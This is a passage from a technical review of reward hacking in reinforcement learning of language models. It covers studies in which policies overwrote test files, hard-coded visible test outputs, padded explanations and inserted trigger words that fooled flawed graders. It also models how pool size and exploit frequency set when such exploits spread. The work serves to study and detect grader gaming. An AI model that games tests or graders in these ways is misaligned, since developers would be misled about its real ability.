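In Zhang's explanation, the weak tests select mistakes that the models already make, and training doesn't teach the policy to look for gaps in the tests. The policy writes an ordinary wrong program, the original tests miss the bug, and the program is rewarded along with the correct ones. The flat trend and the close match with an audit of untrained models both fit this explanation.

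Zhang tested the explanation more directly on 11 exercises where a characteristic wrong output kept recurring. The untrained models made new attempts, and Zhang kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The characteristic outputs were already present in these attempts. On nine of the 11 exercises, they were at least as common there as among the accepted errors from training, though other ways of pooling the models give seven or ten.

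This is weaker evidence about real bugs than the count suggests. On at least four of the 11 exercises, Zhang had attributed most of the failures in the Qwen runs to the extra tests or to slow code. One of these exercises shows the largest apparent change, from 50% of accepted errors before training to 94.5% after it, but its characteristic "wrong" output follows the task description.

Zhang also checked whether the policy had settled on particular wrong programs. On the exercise with the largest recurring channel, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were distinct, and a search of every model's accepted errors found no code that appeared to target the tests. This is good evidence that the policy had not memorized a program like the table of answers in Rajan's audit, but weaker evidence that training had not strengthened a mistake, because distinct programs can share a bug. Every accepted error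 on that exercise gave the characteristic wrong output, both before and after training.

The policy's probabilities might change before its programs visibly do. For deepseek-coder and Llama, Zhang compared how much training had raised the log-probability of incorrect programs that passed the tests and of correct programs of similar length. Any extra gain for the incorrect programs was too small to detect, at a resolution of about 0.001 to 0.0024 nats of log-probability per token. An undetected extra gain of 0.002 nats would make each token about 0.2% more likely and a 100-token program about 22% more likely.

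The mechanism claims are all exploratory, and Zhang limits them to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short runs. The hacked share could follow a different pattern for larger models on longer tasks, because a larger model is better able to work out what a test checks and a longer task has more places for a gap in the tests.

### Doubling the run

Zhang also tested whether 400 steps had been too short, using new 800-step runs for deepseek-coder and Llama with three seeds per condition. Zhang registered the criterion for growth in advance. By the same arithmetic as before, these runs made 6.4 epochs, with about 51 rollouts per task.

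The main measure was the share of groups in which every pass was an accepted error. It changed by less than 0.1 points over the whole run in both models and was no higher in the second half than in the first. Meanwhile, the rate of genuine passes rose by about 6 points for deepseek-coder and 10 for Llama.

The deepseek-coder result is stronger evidence than the Llama result. The deepseek-coder runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points from a starting level near 14%, while the Llama runs had about a 37% chance of detecting a four-point rise. For a small model and six epochs, the evidence rules out a large increase but not a modest one.

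Six epochs is also little repetition compared with some earlier runs. Tan's Dafny run made 13 epochs, and Wang and colleagues' one-problem runs produced over a million rollouts of the same question. The drift equations suggest that Zhang's runs may have improved the models too little to show accumulation even if it occurs. In the earlier worked example, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 50% increases the hacked share only from 75% to about 77%. Zhang's models gained 6 to 10 points, so an increase of the size the equations predict would be within the noise.

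So the experiment is good evidence against early accumulation, and against the idea that any gap in a test suite quickly becomes an exploit. We can't infer from it what happens on a small pool in epoch 50, when most tasks have pass rates near 100%.

### Policies that learned to hard-code tests

In other experiments, training did lead policies to exploit the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, and it earns reward when the test passes. A separate check of the arithmetic shows whether the model solved the problem, but doesn't affect the reward.

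Of eight models trained with GRPO on about 4,000 problems for five epochs, two learned to cheat from this training alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was cheating on about 60% of problems by the end, changing the target to match an expression it could compute. The other six models improved at the real task.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Most of these models then began to cheat within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B still never learned to cheat. When the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating.

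In this environment, the models mostly cheated by rewriting the test or the problem. The trained models hard-coded answers when the team gave them HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. The team counted a solution as hard-coded if it passed the visible tests and a judge model found that it copied values from them or returned fixed outputs. The rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat without contaminated examples, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rates were lower on harder problems from LeetCode.

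These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the judge agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially. The rate is also a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would rise if a model got worse at solving problems honestly. Still, a tenfold rise is hard to explain by noise. The models had never trained on HumanEval problems, so they can't have learned the outputs over repeated epochs and instead copied them from the prompt.

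There is similar evidence from released models. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models labelled examples and asked for the rule behind them, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right labels. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, while models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not. The two groups differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

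*X-Coder* (2026) reports a case in which a model kept hard-coding answers after reinforcement learning, although this did not help it pass hidden tests. Among 700 inspected solutions to competitive programming problems, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and another four gave constant or degenerate guesses. Of these 60 solutions, 59 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct algorithm.

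Zhang also cites *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which uses a testbed to study policies that hard-code known test cases. According to Zhang, Taufeeque and colleagues mention the natural case, in which an honest but wrong solution passes weak tests, only as a rare occurrence. In Zhang's runs, such solutions account for all of the confirmed wrong code, so the two experiments differ in the kind of error as well as in the result.

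### What separates the two outcomes

The number of epochs doesn't explain why Khalifa and colleagues' results differ from Zhang's. An epoch in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment takes about 125 steps (4,000 problems at 32 per step), so the fine-tuned models began to cheat before they had seen most problems a second time. Zhang's models returned to each exercise three to six times and showed no growth.

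| Experiment | Repetition | What earned undeserved reward | Did it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 250 exercises, 3.2 to 6.4 epochs | a different wrong program on each exercise | no |
| Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning only | about 4,000 problems, 5 epochs | similar edits to the files on every problem | in 2 of 8 models |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after contaminated fine-tuning | the same | the same | in most models, mostly within an epoch |

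The most important difference is probably the number of tasks on which a behavior earns undeserved reward. Overwriting the test works on every Countdown problem, so u is near 1. A program that mishandles an empty string earns undeserved reward only on an exercise whose tests omit that case, so u is near 1/N. Hard-coding falls between the two, as it did in Rajan's audit.

An experiment in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is consistent with this. It used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of planted exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. No single exploit worked on every problem, but the problem descriptions contained hints. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In the run that EleutherAI published, the gap between the flawed and secure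 verifiers' rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that thin tests had missed, the same kind of error that Zhang studied.

Exploit rates also vary by model. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13 without asking for exploits. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. A negative result from one model family is therefore weak evidence about another.

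The outcomes also differ because of how often the policy already cheats, as the effect of the 1.2% of contaminated examples shows. By the raw count, about 15% of the passes from Zhang's models at the start were wrong solutions that the tests accepted, but these were many different mistakes, and none was a general way of getting past the tests.

The last difference is what the policy can learn about the tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the grader was hidden during training, and the policy became better at testing its own work. On one task, the code had to support default parameter values in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model supported and tested only the anonymous form, and failed. The trained model started from the named example in the specification and then tried many variants. The paper's proposed explanation is that when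 a policy can't see the grader, its own tests of the stated requirements are the best available guide to the reward. This is an illustration, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier point that a policy can copy from tests it can read and otherwise has to reach a gap by chance, as Zhang's models apparently did. Repeated epochs could then make the program that reached the gap more common, but testing this would require varying only the number of epochs, which none of these experiments did.

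## Overfitting to a verifier used on every task

In Zhang's runs, each gap in a test suite earned reward on only one exercise, and the hacked share stayed flat. A grader that scores the whole pool can have flaws that earn reward on every task. A policy overfits to a verifier when its reward rises under the training grader but not under an independent one, which doesn't make the same mistakes. Held-out tasks alone can't reveal this, as Tan's Dafny run showed.

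When the same code or judge model grades every response, its quirks are shared errors almost by construction. If it passes any answer that contains a certain word, that word earns reward on every task (u = 1) and no task discourages it. A quirk can also be shared when the accepted answers differ. A checker that passes any number within 10% of the right one accepts different numbers on each problem, but it rewards stopping at a rough answer on all of them.

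### Planted errors on decimal sums

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted quirks like these in an otherwise exact grader. Each task was a sum such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could compute the right answer and track the policy's true accuracy alongside its reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct grader.

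They then scored each trained model on 500 new sums with the exact grader:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
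| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The random errors and the persistent rejections of correct answers both delayed learning, meaning that accuracy lagged behind the clean run and then mostly caught up. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this delay for random errors. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only slowed the policies down. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

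In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off well below the clean run's. Under near-miss acceptance, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader passes) reached nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout in almost every group passed, so the advantages were zero and training stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, presumably because a policy still has to do most of the arithmetic to get within 10% of the correct answer.

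The plateau partly reflects a loss of reliability. The Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the sums when given 16 attempts per question, compared with 91.0% for the clean policy. The untrained Qwen scored 53.3% on single attempts when Egashira and colleagues made its sampling less random, so some of the rise from 20.6% to the plateau probably came from more consistent output.

All of this happened without repeating a task. By step 50 the policy had seen 3,200 questions, each once. A full run used 32,000 distinct questions from a pool of 50,000, or 0.64 of an epoch, so a larger pool would have made no difference.

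The initial error rate also predicted the damage poorly. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the grader accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. This grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided interval rewards consistent overestimates or consistent underestimates, which the policy can learn.

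### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Both words guarantee a pass and so earn the same reward, but the policy behaved differently with each. It wrote "Certainly" at the top of an otherwise normal solution. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and then invented the output, reporting −33.054 instead of 79.637 on the sum above.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*. They score the rollouts with the exact grader, calculate each one's advantage within its group, and average over the rollouts that contain the trigger t:

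C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that a correct grader would have given. In a group of four rollouts with one correct, the correct rollout gets +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. C is +0.58 if the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears in two wrong ones. A positive C means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

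To test whether this predicts the outcome, they chose about 60 three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model already used in 5–15% of its answers. They then trained one policy per phrase against a grader that passed any answer containing it. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
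| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Phrases with a negative one led to collapse if they were common at the start and had little effect if they were rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to copy the prompt repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy stopped using it before it became common.

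The starting policy matters for the same reason. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did no harm. The near-miss flaw harmed this model more than the base models, and accuracy collapsed at most thresholds. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding close answers did not push it to improve.

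The flaw also has to be reliable. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the word. This is probably because the policy favours whichever behaviour earns more reward. An honest policy can get about 90% of these sums right, which earns more than a trick that works 80% or 50% of the time but less than one that always works.

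Using the exact grader once every ten steps also helped, mostly removing the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it every second step. In most of these runs, the policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These results held across three seeds, and OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern. But Egashira and colleagues planted simple flaws, usually one at a time, and mostly chose triggers that the model already produced. A real verifier's flaws may be harder to trigger.

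### Graders that overrate bad explanations

Conditional advantage depends on both the flaw and the policy. Examining the grader alone, before spending compute on training, would be more convenient. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tried this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly, including whether the model gave the right reasons.

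The tasks use a rule-based gate of the kind that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The gate's decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the login level, and the model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers).

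Arunkumar and colleagues then built flawed graders and measured each one's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps and tested it on four gates it had never trained on. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Training grader | Selection error | True score after training |
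|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two seeds) |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two seeds) |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the allow/block word | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 (two seeds) |

The "enough features" grader is the clearest case of overfitting to a verifier. In the 0.667 run, the grader's score on the unseen gates reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The policy had learned to pad its answers with extra features, because a set that lists nearly every feature is always sufficient. By the end, it was citing eight features when three determined the decision. Padding works on any gate, so it also worked on the unseen ones. The recall-only grader does not penalize extra features either, and it led to the same padding.

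The grader that checked only the decision word failed differently, because the policy already got that word right. Nearly every rollout passed, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

Some inaccurate graders did no measurable harm. Training with a grader that was missing one rule led to 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as with the exact grader. Its scores were wrong, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and a group-relative update depends mostly on the ranking. A judge model with a selection error of 0.090 also did no measurable harm (0.865), though that is a single run.

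Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage grew with the selection error and with the share of training steps that carried any signal. For the same amount of misranking, graders that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. When they repeated the work in a second software framework, the "enough features" grader again caused a loss in all ten runs, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven. The loss was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, so the audit is promising as a warning but can't yet be used to predict how bad a run will be.

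Two related methods also examine the grader early. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes the verifier, feeding it many generated inputs to expose defects. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts from published tricks that fool judge models and identifies which ones a policy exploits when trained against a given judge, so developers can screen judges in advance.

### A weak judge and a stronger one

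Medical advice and scientific explanations have no exact grader, so developers often use a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt and a judge model that decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way for five epochs on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts.

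The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% and 92% of the medical criteria, respectively. The panel graded the policies throughout but never supplied the training reward.

On the medical prompts, the weak judge's reward rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

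Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit, and counted how many of these the whole panel rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63% at first, 75% at the end | 19–28% throughout |

So the strong judge still gave some undeserved credit, but the rate didn't grow. The weak judge's 39% and 63% come from the first checkpoints, well within the first epoch. The later rise could have happened because the policy found more of the judge's mistakes, or because it ran out of genuine improvements while the mistakes continued at the same rate. The fall on HealthBench suggests that at least some of the rise reflected real deterioration. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and didn't vary the number of epochs, so the later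 rise can't be attributed to repetition.

The mistakes themselves were general ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 bad credits and found three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them (36.0%).
- The judge credited something that the response never stated (34.6%).
- The response covered the right topic but not the specific point (29.4%).

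These proportions hardly changed over training and differed little between medicine and science or between the two judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. A judge that credits partly met criteria will do so on any rubric, so prompts share this error even though each has its own criteria.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a flawed rubric. When a panel of three models graded with the rubric, it preferred the strong-judge medical policy to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared the responses without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were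 wrong. This second kind of overfitting, to the rubric, showed up only when the evaluation replaced the judge and also removed the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They generate answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. This measure tracked the panel's reward closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's own reward peaked only at or near the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop.

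### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Helff and colleagues use a renaming test to catch models that pass their train puzzles by listing each train's direction instead of giving a rule. They check the model's finished answer against a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but the same colours and other properties. A rule such as "carries a red car" still sorts the trains correctly, but a list of the old names matches nothing. The test also catches disguised lists, such as a GPT-5 answer that had the form of a rule but only named one car from each train. It needs only the final output, so it works on closed models.

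It matters that Helff and colleagues renamed the trains after the model had answered. If they had renamed them first and asked again, the model could have listed the new names and still passed. The labels are in every prompt, so the shortcut requires no memory of earlier tasks.

Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 and GPT-5 nano on 368. The two Olmo 3 models tested never took it, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning, took it on 13. More than 90% of all shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues interpret this as extra computation going into the search for shortcuts. A model that reasons longer may also notice more often that its rule is wrong and that it needs something else to submit.

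Their training experiment is better evidence about cause, because its two runs differed only in the verifier. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the renaming check. In the first run, the two scores rose together until around step 250. After that, the original verifier's reward kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Each setup was run only once.

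### Cheating that starts in the fine-tuning data

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, the models that began to cheat after the contaminated fine-tuning fit the definition of overfitting to a verifier, because their training reward kept rising while their rate of genuine solutions fell.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning set, keeping its size at 2,000 by replacing honest examples with cheating ones. Three small models started cheating earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a cheating rate of about 80% regardless of the share. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% when the share was 5% and roughly 50% when it was higher, so the fine-tuning data can affect how often a model ends up cheating as well as how soon it starts.

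The examples may also have taught a specific method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, cheated almost entirely by overriding the check in the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the target number. The trained models turned to hard-coding on HumanEval, so they apparently carried over a general tendency to satisfy the check, using whatever method the new task allowed.

When Khalifa and colleagues deducted up to 0.75 from the reward for detected cheating, the rate of hard-coding on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, even though the penalty had applied only to file edits in the arithmetic environment. Those edits were easy to detect by comparing the files before and after. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the highest rate of genuine solutions of any method they tried, about 78%.

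### Twenty-five checkable instructions

Shared graders can also be short pieces of code. IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, has 25 constraint templates, such as a minimum length or a required keyword, and checks each one with a short Python function. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraints. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

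Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the 25 constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because they chose hard constraints for the new benchmark, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Their training runs are more informative. In one comparison, policies trained on the same constraints but with different numbers (a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training, and 1 to 20 in the test) consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test range. Policies trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the exact range, and often better.

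*VerIF* provides some counterevidence. Its training data covered only five constraint types, yet performance improved on most of IFEval's types, including ones outside those five. The gains were larger for types in the training data.

In this kind of training, the number of prompts overstates the variety of the checks. Pyatkin and colleagues used about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments, but their training constraints came from only 54 templates, 25 from IFEval and 29 new ones. Each checking function therefore scores more than a thousand prompts on average, even if every prompt has only one constraint. The templates were still varied enough for the training to generalize. One 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose constraints it had never trained on.

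The same model got worse at answering the question. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt posed a word problem about a flower shop and also asked for certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The policy repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold, and the published part of its response does not address the problem. The checking functions test only the constraints, so this habit earns reward on any prompt.

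When Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model that rates overall quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6. The IFEval score fell back to 86.1 and the IFBench score to 30, so the policy also lost most of its gain on new constraints. However, this run had only 1,100 steps.

### Change the task, then change the grader

A model can raise its training reward without learning the skill, either by memorizing tasks or by learning the grader's quirks. Two tests distinguish these cases. The first keeps the grader and changes the task, for example by giving a geometry problem new side lengths. The second rescores the model's responses to the original task with an independent grader.

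| What the policy learned | Changed task, same grader | Same task, independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | reward holds | reward holds |
| The correct answer to one task | reward falls | reward holds |
| A false answer from a wrong key | reward falls | reward falls |
| A habit that the grader rewards everywhere | reward holds | reward falls |

The policy that stored 84 for the triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 would fail on new sides, but any correct grader would still accept its answer to the original. A policy that starts every answer with "Certainly" would still pass on new sums, but an exact grader would reject its wrong answers. The wind problem's answer of 12.8 would fail both with new numbers and with a correct grader. A policy can learn several of these things at once, so it makes sense to run the test on many tasks.

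Each change can mislead. A changed task may be harder, as some of IFBench's constraints are, so the untrained model should attempt both versions for comparison. An independent grader may be stricter, so the test is whether its score rises along with the training reward. The grader also has to measure the specific behavior that went wrong. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding policy on real access rules, it cited nearly every feature and got the highest combined score of all the models, 0.779. Its precision was tied for the lowest, but its high recall hid this in the combined score.

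Running both checks at several points in training would also show whether repetition causes the gaps. Memorization can appear only after the policy has repeated a task, so the gap between original and changed tasks should develop over several epochs. The gap between graders can appear much earlier, and on the decimal sums it appeared before the policy had seen a tenth of the pool.

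## How pool size and starting frequency set the time of an exploit

An exploit that works on only one task should behave like a memorized answer, because the policy can collect the reward again only by returning to that task. This suggests that training on more tasks should delay such exploits.

An update can reinforce a response only after the policy has sampled it. If an exploit is rare, the policy needs many attempts at a task before it first samples the exploit. At a fixed compute budget, a larger pool gives the policy fewer attempts at each task, so it should find each exploit later.

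Each step of this argument holds only under some condition. On a single task, a policy has to sample an exploit before it can learn it, but shared parameters let it learn a trick on one task and use it on another where it has never tried it. Many of the errors that graders accept also aren't rare, and in Zhang's Qwen runs the policy probably wrote the common ones in its first epoch. A developer who buys ten times as many tasks and trains ten times as long gives each task as many attempts as before. In that case, the conclusion depends on whether "later" refers to the exploit on a given task or to a trick that works on all of them.

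### Sampling an exploit on one task

Suppose each task has its own wrong answer that the grader accepts, and the policy writes it in a fraction p of its rollouts. With eight rollouts per visit, the chance that the exploit has appeared at least once on a given task after E epochs is

1 − (1 − p)^(8E)

| Share of rollouts with the exploit (p) | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
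| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% |

Repetition matters most for errors with intermediate starting frequencies (the middle rows). An error that the policy initially makes 10% of the time appears on more than half of its tasks in the first epoch, however large the pool is, while one that it makes 0.01% of the time still hasn't appeared on 92% of tasks after 100 epochs.

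Now fix the budget at 800,000 rollouts and take p = 0.1%:

| | Pool of 1,000 tasks | Pool of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 10 |
| Rollouts per task | 800 | 80 |
| Chance that the exploit has appeared on a given task | 55% | 7.7% |
| Tasks where it has appeared at least once | 551 | 769 |
| Tasks where it has appeared on two or more visits | 190 | 27 |
| Visits to a task whose exploit has already appeared | 31% | 3.5% |

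A larger pool delays the exploit on any given task. The chance that a task's exploit has appeared reaches one half after about 87 epochs, which takes 0.7 million rollouts in the small pool and 7 million in the large one. But the policy in the large pool finds exploits on more tasks in total, because both runs contain about 800 exploiting rollouts and more of those in the small pool fall on tasks whose exploit has already appeared.

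The large pool's advantage comes after the policy discovers an exploit, because the policy rarely revisits that task and gets rewarded for the exploit again. In the small pool, the policy revisits each task where it has found the exploit an average of 56 times, compared with fewer than five in the large one.

This calculation ignores learning between visits, which is a large omission. If one rewarded rollout makes the exploit more likely, later visits in the small pool will contain many more exploits than the table shows. The drift within one task, which slows in proportion to 1/N at a fixed budget, would widen the gap further wherever the exploit is already the most common way to pass. But a policy that learns to solve a task will write the exploit less often, and a group in which every rollout passes gives no update. The calculation also assumes that every task has an exploit and that all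 the exploits are equally rare, while Zhang's audit flagged 77 of 250 exercises.

### An exploit that works everywhere

For a shared exploit, the expected number of samples after S steps is p·S·B·G, where B·G is the number of rollouts per step. This doesn't depend on the pool size N, so a larger pool doesn't delay the exploit. At p = 0.1%, the expected number is again 800 for both pools, and the first sample comes after about 1,000 rollouts on average, or by the fourth step if each step has 256 rollouts.

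More generally, if the grader accepts the response on a fraction u of tasks and the policy writes it equally often on every task, the expected number of rewarded samples per step is p·u·B·G. Pool size affects this number only through u, which is 1/N for an exploit that works on one task. This calculation also leaves out learning between steps.

### Planted words at six starting frequencies

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an experiment on the effect of p alone. Prime Intellect sells reinforcement learning infrastructure, and the same post offers free credits for its hosted training. Its researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128, on a prompt that asked for a story about an ancient forest. They secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word, with a separate run for each word.

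| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words spread later but kept becoming more common. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories at step 100, and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency is low enough to be safe, because a rare exploit only takes longer to spread. In Khalifa and colleagues' HumanEval tests, exploit-like behaviour in Qwen3-8B also rose, from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

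The ranking of the three rarest words is uncertain. All six frequencies are exact multiples of 1/640, so the researchers probably counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.01% to almost 0.9%. The post also reports no repeat runs.

Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the starting frequency saves three to five steps above about 1%, and says that the relationship flattens below that. The table fits the estimate, but only "copper" and "ocean" show the flattening. "Midnight" was a little over three times as common as "ocean" and took 26 fewer steps, while "copper" was twice as common as "Tuesday" and took at least 55 fewer. The words also differ in how well they suit the prompt. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five points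 (stories with "iron" rose by 20), so the policy apparently had to learn to write a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, changed almost nothing else.

The frequency test provides no evidence about the effect of pool size, because all its stories came from one prompt. The pool had only one task, so any exploit specific to that task was also shared across the whole pool.

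In other runs, Prime Intellect rewarded both the word "silver" and meeting some checkable writing constraints, so the policy could also earn reward honestly. "Silver" appeared in half of the responses by step 38 when the policy could not meet the constraints, by steps 47 and 51 when it already met them, and by steps 58 and 77 when it could improve on them gradually.

### Counting the rewards before an exploit takes hold

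In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin varied both p and u. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 such patterns and on what share of 471 problems the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates by the 256 rollouts in a step to get the pattern's *exposure*, p·u·B·G in the notation above.

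The policy rarely wrote these patterns unprompted (19 of 174,760 sampled responses), so the team planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of those answers. They counted an exploit as started when its share of the evaluation answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

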